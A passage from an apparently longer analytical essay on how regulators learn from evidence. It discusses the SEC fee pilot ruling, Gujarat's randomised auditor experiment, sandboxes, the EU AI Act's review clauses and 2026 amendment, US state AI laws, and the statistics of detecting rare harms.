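The SEC later planned an experiment with the fees that stock exchanges charge. On most American exchanges, a broker who posts an offer to buy or sell earns a small rebate, and a broker who accepts the offer pays a fee that funds the rebate. The SEC had capped the fee at $0.003 per share since 2005. Brokers generally keep the rebates, so they may send a customer's order to the exchange that pays them best instead of the one likely to get the customer the best deal. Defenders replied that rebates benefit everyone by encouraging brokers to post better prices.

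In 2016 an advisory committee voted 15 to 1 to recommend an experiment, and the SEC adopted one in December 2018. The stated purpose of the SEC's *Transaction Fee Pilot for NMS Stocks* was to study how fees and rebates affect where brokers send orders and how well markets work. The agency would randomly choose 1,460 stocks, lower the fee cap to $0.001 for half of them, and keep the cap but ban rebates for the other half. The pilot would last one year, or two if the SEC extended it, and data would be collected for six months before and six months after.

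The exchanges sued. The new limits would apply to them but not to the private trading venues they competed with. Those venues, together with brokers' own systems, handled about a third of all trading. The SEC had conceded that the pilot might raise some investors' costs.

The D.C. Circuit unanimously struck down the pilot in *New York Stock Exchange LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2020). It held that Congress had not given the SEC power to impose costly and unequal requirements merely to collect data that might reveal a problem. The agency had described both sides of the debate about rebates without taking either, and had not said what it would do with the results. "Rules are not adopted in search of regulatory problems to solve," the court wrote. The court expressly left undecided the exchanges' other objection, that the agency had failed to weigh costs against benefits, although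 Cohen and colleagues take that to be why the pilot fell.

Judge Pillard agreed with the result but thought the case much closer. In a separate opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the judge wrote that the SEC "assuredly" may run pilots to help solve problems it has identified, even at some cost to firms. One trading company had counted 17 SEC-sponsored pilots under way in 2018. Pillard thought the agency erred by saying only that the fee system *may* be harming investors, and that it should have stated the suspected problem, explained how the data could confirm or refute it, and indicated what it might do in each case. The judge added that stating a hypothesis does not prejudge the answer.

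Pillard's version is the better guide for regulators. It requires a few pages of explanation that any good experiment needs, and an agency that can't write them probably isn't ready to start. The short-sale pilot would very likely have met it. The SEC doubted that a particular rule worked and had published the options it was considering. It was also lifting a restriction, which gave firms less reason to sue.

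The majority's reasoning is harder to accept in light of what followed. In 2024 the SEC lowered the fee cap to $0.001 for almost the whole market, the same cap it had wanted to test on 730 stocks. The exchanges sued again, and in 2025 the same court upheld the rule. This time the agency had taken a position and defended it, and it was treating all stocks alike. Still, it is strange that the SEC could impose the lower cap on almost the whole market but could not test it on a small part of the market first. If agencies conclude that courts are more likely to uphold a confident general rule than an experiment that admits uncertainty, they will learn less and make larger mistakes.

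### Who pays the auditor?

Perhaps the most useful experiment for regulators, in the Indian state of Gujarat, tested a rule about the reliability of the regulator's own information. Gujarat required many factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose the customer.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution control board to test an alternative over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a new system, while the rest went on hiring their own auditors. Under the new system, the board's partners chose each factory's auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements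 to check whether the auditors had told the truth. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The old system was very unreliable. Its auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Unusually many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary between factories. The reduction was modest, but the worst polluters made most of it.

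A regulator that relied on the old audits would have concluded that its pollution limits were working well, and might even have loosened them. Scheduled reviews would not have helped while the audit results were false. The researchers could expose the problem only because they sent their own people to take measurements.

The experiment could not show which part of the new system mattered, because random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements were all introduced together. A regulator that adopted only one of them could not count on the same improvement. Still, the board acted on the results in 2015, ordering that auditors across the state be assigned at random.

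This experiment was also easier to justify than the SEC's fee pilot. Every factory still faced the same pollution limits and was still audited. The only difference was who chose and paid the auditor, and a factory owner would find it hard to claim a right to a more lenient one. Regulators who worry about treating firms unequally could experiment with how they inspect and enforce before they experiment with what the law requires.

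### What a sandbox can and cannot show

Most governments that want to learn from trials have chosen the regulatory sandbox, which is much looser than a randomised experiment. Selected firms try products under adapted rules or with the regulator's guidance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first sandbox in 2016, for financial technology. More than 70 jurisdictions have since copied the idea, according to *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026), and the EU's AI Act is the first law to oblige member states to set up sandboxes.

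In the best study of the British sandbox, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues found that firms raised about 15 per cent more capital after entering, and that their chance of raising any capital rose by half. The firms were also more likely to survive and obtained more patents.

Simply comparing firms inside the sandbox with firms outside it would have shown little about the sandbox's effect. The regulator admits firms whose products seem new, useful to consumers and ready to test, and such firms would probably have attracted investors anyway. Because the regulator admitted firms in successive groups, Cornelli and colleagues could reduce this problem by comparing fairly similar firms that entered at different times. This makes their estimate credible, though firms might still apply just when their prospects are improving.

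Even if the estimate is exactly right, it is evidence only about business support. Investors may have treated admission as a seal of approval, or valued the firm's better understanding of the law. The study doesn't show whether customers were safer, or whether any financial rule should change. To learn either from a sandbox, the regulator would have to record what happened to customers and compare it with outcomes under the ordinary rule.

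Sandboxes are better at revealing that a rule is unclear or unworkable. If five firms in a row can't tell whether a requirement covers their product, the regulator doesn't need a comparison group to know that its guidance is unclear. This kind of learning is inexpensive and often valuable, so regulators shouldn't dismiss sandboxes for being poor experiments.

Deckenbrunnen and colleagues worry that even the simpler lessons about AI will not reach the European Commission. Under the AI Act, developers produce the evidence, national authorities and EU bodies collect it, and the Commission decides whether to propose changes. Suppose two countries test recruitment software for bias. One compares how often the software shortlists men and women, and the other compares how often it wrongly rejects them. Both report a "fairness score", but nobody can combine the two scores or use them to tell which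 product is fairer. With hundreds of written reports in different formats, officials may also lack the time to compare them.

Their remedy is a *technical sandbox*, a standard testing environment that authorities could use within the legal one. It would need four things:

- a common, machine-readable template that sets out which requirements a test covers and how;
- a shared data format that can keep individual results as well as averages;
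- standard documentation for each testing tool;
- agreed definitions of every measure.

Developers who assess their own products and the private bodies that certify some high-risk systems could use the same environment. This matters because sandboxes will handle only a small fraction of the AI systems on the market.

The proposal is sensible but untested. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to turn an idea like fairness into a number. They also report that firms are hesitant to join a sandbox, partly because it may not protect them from penalties under other laws, such as the rules on medical devices. If the cautious firms stay away, the evidence will come from an even less typical group.

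Common formats would let authorities compare sandboxes, but would not provide a comparison group. An authority with more qualified applicants than places could create one by admitting firms by lottery and following both winners and losers. The results would apply only to the kind of firm that volunteers, and with twenty or thirty firms, only large effects would be detectable. They would still be more informative than a report on how well the chosen firms did.

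## How do AI laws revise themselves, and have they learned anything yet?

The AI laws passed since 2024 contain many review provisions, but these have not yet shown whether the rules reduce harm, mostly because the rules have barely begun to apply. The EU postponed the main duties in its AI Act, and Colorado replaced its AI law, before either could produce results. The European Commission has completed one yearly review of the AI Act, nine months late, and concluded that it had too little experience to judge most of what it was reviewing.

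The AI Act sorts AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It allows *high-risk* uses, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan, but developers have to test and document these systems and make sure people can oversee them. Chatbot providers and makers of synthetic images mainly have to disclose that AI is involved, and most other systems face no new duties.

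### A redesign while the draft was still open

The Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted systems by intended purpose, so it did not fit the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The European Parliament added duties for such models to its version of the draft in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for them that autumn, and in December the negotiators agreed on a separate chapter for *general-purpose* models. All developers of these models must document them. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with *systemic risk*, must also test them for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents.

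Legislators could make this correction without using a review clause because they hadn't finished the law. But they gave the new chapter two parts that can change without another statute: a computing threshold and a code of practice.

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Under *Article 51*, as published online by the European Commission, the Commission "shall" amend this figure by delegated act when necessary, for instance because better algorithms achieve the same results with less computing. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes this as a statutory duty. But the Commission decides what is necessary, and no date or indicator requires it to check. The figure was still 10^25 when the amended Act took effect in July 2026.

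The threshold is easy to adjust because computing power is easy to count, but it is harder to find out where the threshold should be. The Commission would want to know whether models just below it cause fewer serious incidents than models just above it, but this chapter requires incident reports only from developers of models above it. As a partial workaround, the Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk because of what it can do, however little computing went into it. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Having to do so repeatedly would be good evidence that the threshold was too high.

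The code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary and describes how developers can meet their duties under the chapter. The Act calls for codes to state their objectives and, where appropriate, include performance indicators, and for signatories to report on outcomes. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, the Commission and a board of national representatives must "regularly monitor and evaluate" whether the code achieves its objectives. The Commission must also publish its assessment of whether the code is adequate.

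The code's text comes closer to planned adaptation than most of the Act because it provides for both re-examination and evidence. But the evidence comes largely from the companies, and American agencies have found words like "regularly" easy to ignore. The amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve codes formally, on the ground that they have limited legal effect. That should make the code easier to revise, but also leave it weak.

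### What the Commission has to review

The European Commission's *Article 112*, another page of the online edition, gives the rest of the timetable. The table combines the timetable with the rules on who can make changes.

| Part of the Act | When the Commission must review it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Every year | Parliament and the Council, by new legislation |
| High-risk uses within eight listed areas, such as employment | Every year | The Commission, by delegated act |
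| The eight areas themselves | By August 2028, then every four years | Parliament and the Council |
| Computing threshold | No fixed date | The Commission, by delegated act |
| The Act as a whole | By August 2029, then every four years | Parliament and the Council |

The difference between the first two rows is deliberate. In *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly introduction to the Act, Smuha (2025) notes that the annexes can be updated but the list of prohibitions can't. A ban is a severe measure, so it seems reasonable to leave bans to elected legislators, even though they take longer.

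The Commission can remove uses from the high-risk list as well as add them. The third paragraph of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* allows removal if the use no longer poses significant risks and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, Schrepel mistakenly writes that the Commission can only add uses.

Adding a use to the list will probably be easier than removing one. To add a use, the Commission has to show that it is at least as risky as those already listed, and it may rely on reports of harm or documented allegations. To remove one, the Commission has to show that something once dangerous has become safe. Suppose recruitment software seldom discriminates once its developers have to test it for bias. If that is only because of the testing, lifting the duty would end the good record. To find out, the Commission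 would need to compare the software with similar products that the duty doesn't cover, perhaps in other countries.

It is also unclear when the Commission may start changing the list. Article 7 is in a part of the Act that the 2026 amendment postponed, and artificialintelligenceact.eu lists December 2027 as the earliest date it applies. But the Commission has written that monitoring and revision apply even before the high-risk rules do. Read literally, the Act requires the Commission to review the list every year but does not let it make changes until December 2027 at the earliest.

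Article 112 requires the reports due every four years from 2028 to cover the money and staff of national authorities, the fines that countries impose, the state of technical standards, and the number of companies entering the market. This information is useful, but it describes either the regulators' activity or the health of the industry. A report could cover every item without establishing whether fewer people lose a job offer to faulty software. English fisheries officials had the same problem when they counted port visits.

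### The first yearly review

Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* that the European Commission had missed the August 2025 deadline for its first review. The Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) appeared on 20 May 2026 and drew on the views of member states, a public consultation and a database of incidents.

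Most of the countries in the discussions said it was too early to change either list. The consultation received 547 replies, including 150 from companies and 56 from civil society groups. Just over 10 per cent of respondents proposed new bans, and about 20 per cent wanted to extend the high-risk list. The Commission counted respondents who didn't answer these questions as satisfied with the lists, so the replies don't show how many were satisfied.

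The incidents came from a database that the OECD compiles automatically, mostly from news coverage. It contained 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, such as those on copyright. The Commission looked more closely at about 30 per cent, or roughly 1,100. About two-thirds of these concerned practices that the Act already bans or that might deserve a ban, and the rest concerned high-risk areas.

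These figures can reveal kinds of harm that the drafters overlooked, but they can't measure how common each kind is. The Commission acknowledges that the entries are short, incomplete and often from outside Europe. News coverage also favours some harms over others. A fake video of a politician makes headlines, while a thousand people whom a program wrongly turns down for a loan may never learn that a program was involved. The Commission decided against listing most software for independent study, partly because it had found no incidents involving it. But if such software had taught children badly, newspapers probably wouldn't have reported it.

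The review identified one probable gap in the law, on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It marked many other uses for further monitoring, including therapy chatbots, debt collection, scams and insurance other than life and health cover. The Commission did not judge how well the existing rules worked. It wrote that a more substantial evaluation of the bans would be possible only after they had applied for at least a year. They had already applied for more than fifteen months when it wrote this, but the enforcement rules were not due to start until August 2026, and some countries had not yet chosen enforcement authorities.

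By the standards of McCray and colleagues, this review clearly meets the first condition, because the law committed the Commission to it in advance and the Commission carried it out. It only partly meets the second. Officials made an organised effort to collect evidence, but most of it was opinion or old news, and it was about a year old when they published it. For later reviews, the Commission plans to coordinate monitoring with national authorities, concentrating on the uses it has marked. That could produce much better evidence if the authorities have the staff for it.

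### The duties moved but the reviews did not

The high-risk duties were to begin on 2 August 2026 for uses on the Act's own list, and a year later for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The Act describes the duties in general terms, so developers were to rely on technical standards for details such as how to test a recruitment program for bias. The European standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline for delivering these standards. Many governments were also late setting up the authorities and testing bodies that the Act requires.

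In November 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) offered an event trigger as a solution. For uses on the Act's own list, it would have started the duties six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. Parliament preferred fixed dates, and in March 2026 it voted 569 to 45 for a position that its press release, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, summarised as "clear application dates". The final law adopted fixed dates, as Parliament had wanted.

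The trigger would have brought the duties into force sooner if the standards had arrived early, and guaranteed developers six months with the standards unless the backstop date came first. But developers would have had to plan without knowing the start date, and the Commission would have had the power to choose it. Fixed dates avoid both problems, but if the standards are late again, legislators will face the same choice in 2027 as in 2026.

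Parliament approved the amendment on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The EU published it in its Official Journal on 24 July, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In the preamble, Parliament and the Council explain that the late standards and authorities threatened a "significant increase in implementation costs". In *AI Act*, a press release on the final vote, Parliament said the delay was meant to prevent legal uncertainty.

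The EU had learned from its own preparations that companies could not sensibly comply with rules whose details were unfinished. No one had learned whether the duties protect people, because no developer had yet had to follow them.

The amendment did not change Article 112, so the later reviews will have less to examine than the original legislators intended. The table shows how many months the high-risk duties will have applied when each report is due.

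| Report due | Listed uses: original plan | Listed uses: now | Regulated products: original plan | Regulated products: now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2028 | 24 months | 8 months | 12 months | None |
| 2 August 2029 | 36 months | 20 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| 2 August 2031 | 60 months | 44 months | 48 months | 36 months |

Even these figures are generous, since officials need time to collect data and write a report. In the 2028 report, they must judge whether the Act covers the right areas of life, and they will probably have to finish most of the report within weeks or months of the first duties taking effect. Legislators could have avoided this by setting the review dates at a fixed interval after the duties begin, so that any change to the start date would also move the review.

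Several smaller changes also affect the evidence. Member states now have until 2 August 2027 to open their regulatory sandboxes, a year later than before. The Commission expects sandboxes to help reveal gaps in the law, but those that open at the deadline will have only four months before the first high-risk duties begin. The amendment also removed the Commission's power to impose a standard template for developers' plans for monitoring high-risk systems after release. The Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template. This gives developers more flexibility, but national authorities may be unable to combine the results, as with sandbox reports.

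Most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin will stay exempt until their developers significantly change the design. The amendment clarifies that a developer who has sold one unit before that date can keep selling others of the same design under the exemption. Much of the software in use in 2028 may therefore fall outside the rules. This leaves regulators with less evidence, but it also gives them a comparison group. For example, they could track how often old and new recruitment programs reject qualified women. The comparison would be imperfect because newer programs may be better anyway, and developers might rush products out before the deadline to avoid the duties. It would still be more informative than studying only the systems the rules cover.

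The amendment also loosened a duty that was already in effect. Since February 2025, companies that develop or use AI had been required to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. They now have to "take measures to support" their staff's understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level. According to the amendment's preamble, companies and others had reported that strict obligations did not suit every firm, and data showed an extra burden, particularly on smaller firms. This is the nearest the EU has come to revising an AI rule from experience, but the reasons given concern the burden on firms. The preamble cites no evidence on whether the duty had improved staff's understanding, so the legislators could not weigh what would be lost by loosening it.

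### Did the EU only buy time?

Parliament approved the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Conservative, liberal and far-right groups thought it did not simplify enough, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Greens and The Left saw no need to reopen the Act and complained that the EU had "yielded to blackmail". Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, found a similar split outside Parliament over the EU's wider deregulation programme. Industry called it too slow, and digital-rights groups thought it went too far.

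Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", arguing that they only gave Brussels more time. This is mostly right about the high-risk duties, since developers will face largely the same requirements as before when those duties begin. But besides postponing those duties, the amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that a system used only for convenience or efficiency doesn't count as high-risk unless its failure would endanger someone. It also moved AI in machinery largely under the EU's separate law on machines.

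Officials now have sixteen more months in which high-risk systems operate without the duties. They could use this time to measure how often recruitment and credit software does harm, which would give them the baseline they need to judge the duties later. In the amendment's preamble, lawmakers call for standards, guidance and enough expert staff for the Commission's AI Office, but not for this measurement. Unless the Commission or national authorities decide to collect the data anyway, the reviewers in 2029 will have to estimate earlier rates of harm from news reports.

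### The new ban

The amendment also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, such as "nudification" apps, as well as general image generators that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and whose makers have not taken reasonable precautions. Companies that violate the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It applies from 2 December 2026 and is the ninth ban listed in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview.

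The dates suggest that the yearly review did not prompt this ban, although the Commission's report identifies the gap and the amendment's preamble mentions the duty to keep the bans under review. Parliament had already asked for the ban in March 2026. Matheson's *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act* dates the provisional agreement between Parliament and the Council to 7 May, thirteen days before the Commission sent them its report. Brussels Signal's *European Parliament backs ban on AI sexual abuse images* (2026) links the ban to public anger over sexualised images, so it followed a scandal, as many earlier reforms did.

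The review may still have helped. In March, during the negotiations, the Commission told a member of Parliament by letter that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes. Its report explains that the Act already banned certain systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities, but an app that undresses the person in a photograph doesn't manipulate that person into doing anything. Officials who had spent months sorting incidents were well placed to notice this gap. If they had published their findings sooner, legislators might have acted on the evidence before the public outcry.

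### Colorado's law that never applied

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in May 2024. It required developers and the companies using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and urged legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. A state task force spent several months collecting complaints and suggestions, and reported in February 2025 on where interested groups agreed. That August, the legislature postponed the start to the end of June 2026. In May 2026, it replaced the law with SB 26-189.

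Colorado partly met the first condition, since the governor and legislators expected from the beginning to reconsider the law. It did not meet the second. The task force could report what companies and consumer groups feared, but not how often the duties prevented discrimination or what they cost, because nobody had to comply with them. The original law would have produced some of this information. It would have required companies using high-risk systems to assess the systems' effects every year, and developers to tell the state's attorney general when they discovered discrimination, but both requirements were dropped along with the law.

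Colorado's legislature may have been right to replace its AI law, since a careful reader can see some drafting flaws without data. But other states considering similar duties can learn little from Colorado about the effects of such duties, even though its legislators debated them for two years.

### California, Illinois and the White House

California took a narrower approach in SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Like the EU, it uses a computing threshold to decide which models to cover, but its threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the EU's. By January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must consider whether the definitions of these models and developers are still appropriate and recommend any changes to the legislature.

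This meets the first condition for the definitions, which are the part of the law most likely to go out of date. The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature may ignore them, though publishing them makes that harder. The law also produces new evidence, because another state office collects the incident reports and must publish anonymised summaries from 2027. However, the yearly review covers whom the law should apply to, not whether publishing frameworks makes anyone safer. The incident reports could help to assess safety if somebody were given that task.

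Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits provide new evidence every year, which most AI laws do not, but it is mainly evidence of compliance. Their value also depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. In Gujarat, auditors hired by factories reported only a small fraction of the violations. Illinois could check its auditors as researchers did in Gujarat, by having someone else repeat a sample of their work.

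The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Neither deadline is for checking whether the auditors or the standards have worked. Because no legislature has to vote on an accord, it is easy to revise, but nobody can go to court over a missed review the way campaigners did when the Environmental Protection Agency missed its deadlines.

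### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, propose handing much of this work to competing private regulators. A government would set the results it wants and license private organisations to achieve them. Every AI developer would have to buy regulation from one of these organisations, but could choose which. The government would monitor the results and withdraw the licence of any organisation that failed to achieve them.

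For example, a government might allow medical chatbots to give dangerous advice in no more than one conversation in 100,000. One private regulator might require doctors to review samples of conversations, while another might use software to test each new version. If the second method worked better and cost less, developers would switch to it, and no official would have to amend a rule. Dorf and Sabel recommended comparing local variants in a similar way, but here the variants would belong to companies.

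As a way of learning, the scheme has two weaknesses. Developers would choose their own regulators, so a regulator's good results might only show that it had attracted careful developers. And the government could withdraw licences for poor results only if it could measure those results. It could do so for dangerous advice in everyday conversations, but not for a catastrophe that may happen once or never, because a lax regulator would have the same record as a strict one until the catastrophe happened. Hadfield and Clark recognise that private regulators might compete by being lenient, and rely on the government to prevent this. The government would therefore still need much of the expertise that the scheme is meant to spare it.

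California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, borrowed part of this design. The state's attorney general would have approved private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, to certify that developers had taken suitable precautions. These bodies would also have reported every year on the risks they observed, supplying some of the new evidence that planned adaptation needs. Certification would have been voluntary, whereas Hadfield and Clark would make regulation by a licensed body compulsory. Developers that obtained certification would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their AI.

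The difference matters because a developer benefits from legal protection as soon as it is certified, whatever happens afterwards. Developers would have reason to seek out the most lenient body, and the attorney general might discover the leniency only after people had been hurt. The bill had not become law by the end of 2025. A legislature that revived it could reduce the problem by assigning developers to approved bodies at random, as Gujarat now assigns auditors to factories. Developers could no longer choose a body, which would remove some of the competition that Hadfield and Clark value, but the state could compare the bodies' results fairly.

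## How much evidence does a change of rule need, and what happens if it comes sooner?

Even with random assignment, a state could rank private regulators only after enough incidents had happened to distinguish good regulation from good luck. When serious harm is rare, an agency may need more than a decade of data to confirm that a rule reduced it by a quarter. If the agency revises the rule sooner, it will partly be reacting to chance, and its corrections can leave results worse than if it had done nothing. But if it waits, technology can change which rule is right while the agency is still collecting data.

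### Counting rare harms

Suppose that medical AI software in some country seriously injures an average of 20 patients a year, and a new rule prevents a quarter of these injuries, lowering the average to 15. The agency sees only yearly counts, which vary by chance around these averages. If the injuries happen independently, the typical variation is about the square root of the average, so with an average of 20, nearly all years will have between 11 and 29 injuries. About one year in six would have 15 or fewer even without the rule. With the rule, there would still be about a one in six chance that the year after it took effect had more injuries than the year before.

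Counting incidents for longer makes a rule's effect easier to distinguish from chance variation. Suppose incidents average a per year before the rule and b per year after it. If the agency counts for T years on each side, the expected difference between the two totals is (a − b) × T, and the typical chance variation in that difference is √((a + b) × T). Doubling T therefore doubles the expected difference but increases the chance variation by only about 40 per cent.

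The agency also has to decide how far the difference should exceed the noise. Besides the usual 5 per cent level for significance, researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, which statisticians call *power*. These choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 units of noise, so the expected difference has to be 2.8 times the noise. Solving for T gives:

T = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (a + b) / (a − b)²

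| Incidents a year before | Incidents a year after | Years of data needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 24 |
| 20 | 15 | 11 |
| 20 | 10 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 150 | 1.1 |

With one year of data before the rule and one year after, the agency would have about a 13 per cent chance of detecting the fall from 20 to 15. It would usually report "no significant effect" for a rule that prevents five serious injuries a year. If the agency concluded that the rule was useless and repealed it, those injuries would return.

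Ten times as many incidents would cut the wait to a tenth if the rule had the same proportional effect. This is a strong argument for pooling data between countries, and for the common formats that Deckenbrunnen and colleagues want. If old records gave the agency an almost exact average for the period before the rule, it would need about 6 years of data after the rule instead of 11. Even with a lower standard of proof, accepting a one-in-ten risk of crediting a useless rule with an improvement, the agency would need about 6 years of data both before and after the rule. It may have good reason to act on less evidence where the harm is irreversible.

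The formula relies on two optimistic assumptions. The first is that incidents are independent. Those caused by software often aren't, since one faulty update can injure thirty patients in a week, and such clusters make the counts noisier. The second is that nothing else changes over 22 years, which is unrealistic for AI. The agency could control for other changes by applying the rule to a randomly chosen half of the country's hospitals, but each half would have only half the injuries, so the trial would also take about 22 years.

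The hypothetical reporting agency had the same difficulty. It saw repeats go from 24 in 80 incidents to 24 in 120, but a difference at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if the rule had done nothing. To confirm such a fall by the usual standard, the agency would need about 290 incidents from before the rule and 290 from after it, or roughly three years' worth each.

However, the agency did not need that comparison to decide on a shorter deadline, because staff had read the individual cases and seen how the repeats happened. Reading cases can reveal how a rule fails long before there are enough cases to measure how much good it does. The agency still did not have enough evidence to announce that its rule had cut repeats by a third.

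### Looking too often

An agency facing a wait of several years will be tempted to test the data as they arrive and stop when the result is significant. Each extra test raises the chance of a false alarm, as with the many tests economists ran on the short-selling pilot. If a rule has no effect, five tests at the 5 per cent level, evenly spaced as the data accumulate, have about a 14 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. The chance would be 23 per cent if each test used fresh data, but it is lower because later tests include all the data from earlier ones.

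Medical researchers met this problem decades ago, because doctors running a trial want to stop early if a treatment is clearly helping or harming patients. James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* reports the statistician's calculation that testing ten times at the 5 per cent level raises the overall chance of a false alarm from 5 to nearly 20 per cent. Using a stricter level of 1.07 per cent for each of the ten tests brings the overall chance back to 5 per cent. McPherson also insisted that researchers fix the number and timing of the tests before the trial starts. A regulator could do the same by publishing a timetable of tests along with the rule.

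An indicator trigger, such as the reporting agency's 15 per cent threshold for repeats, is also a repeated test. Suppose the true share of repeats is on target at 10 per cent, and the country has about 110 incidents a year. Chance alone would push the yearly figure over 15 per cent about one year in twenty, and checking a rolling total every month would make false alarms more frequent. False alarms are tolerable when the trigger only opens a review, since staff can look at the cases and close the review, but they would be a serious flaw in a formula that halved the deadline automatically.

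### A bad year is usually followed by a better one

Agencies tend to change a rule after an unusually bad year, which distorts comparisons of results before and after the change, even if every incident is counted correctly. Such a year is usually due partly to bad luck that is unlikely to recur, so the next year will probably be better whatever the agency does. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

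British officials generally put speed cameras where many people had recently crashed, then compared the number of crashes before and after. In *Costing lives or saving lives*, Mountain, Hirst and Maher (2004) examined 62 fixed cameras on roads with a 30 mph limit. Fatal and serious accidents within 500 metres of the cameras had fallen by 34 per cent. The researchers attributed 18 percentage points of this fall to regression to the mean and 5 to the national downward trend. That left 11 points for the cameras, about half of which came from drivers switching to other roads, and this remainder was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

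To estimate what would have happened without a camera, Mountain and colleagues combined each site's own record with the number of accidents a model predicts for a similar road with similar traffic. The fewer accidents the model predicts, the less weight the site's record gets. Suppose the model predicts 8 injury accidents in three years on a stretch of ordinary main road, but 14 happened. With the study's weights, the best estimate for the next three years is about 13, a fall of 8 per cent. If the model predicts 1 accident and 3 happened, the estimate is 1.7, so accidents there would fall by 44 per cent, on average, even if officials did nothing.

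This is why the problem is so severe for rare harms. For injury accidents of all kinds, which were about six times as common in the study, regression to the mean accounted for only 5 percentage points. The cameras reduced these accidents by about 25 per cent, a statistically significant effect. The cameras did prevent injuries, but the most striking figure, the one for serious accidents, was the least reliable evidence of this.

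Later data support this explanation. *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras* (Allsop, 2010), a review for a British motoring charity, includes figures from local partnerships for the three years before the official baseline period. Camera sites in four areas had 757 deaths and serious injuries, or collisions that caused them, in those three years and 910 in the baseline period, while such figures were falling nationally by about 3.5 per cent a year. The baseline years were evidently unusually bad at those sites.

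Researchers disagree about how much to subtract for regression to the mean. For a sample of mobile cameras in towns, a national evaluation found that serious collisions had fallen by 51.6 per cent after allowing for the general trend, but by only 17.6 per cent after also allowing for regression to the mean. Allsop argues that the second figure may be too low. Police and engineers chose sites with a history of speeding crashes that other safety measures couldn't fix, so these roads were probably more dangerous than the ordinary roads in the model. If so, crashes there would have fallen less without cameras than the model predicted. Even after allowing for regression, Allsop estimates that cameras at more than 4,000 sites saved about 1,000 people from death or serious injury in the year to March 2004.

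Officials can make this mistake for years. From 2010, Scotland's camera programme published yearly comparisons that did not allow for the trend or for regression to the mean. Transport Scotland later acknowledged that the comparisons gave no reliable estimate of the cameras' effect.

Chance can mislead a regulator that tightens a rule after a disaster. If the following year is quieter, the agency may credit the new rule and use the same measure next time, even though harm would probably have fallen anyway. Similarly, an agency that loosens a rule after an unusually quiet year may wrongly blame itself when harm returns to normal. Chance also affects schemes that copy the best performers, such as the rolling-rule regime of Sabel and colleagues. The best of fifty local programmes in any one year is probably good, but it has probably also been lucky, so even that programme may be unable to keep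 meeting a standard based on its results.

The simplest protection against regression to the mean is to leave the year that prompted the change out of the baseline. A comparison group works better if the agency randomly assigns the worst cases to the two groups, because both groups then regress equally.

### What happens when a regulator corrects noise

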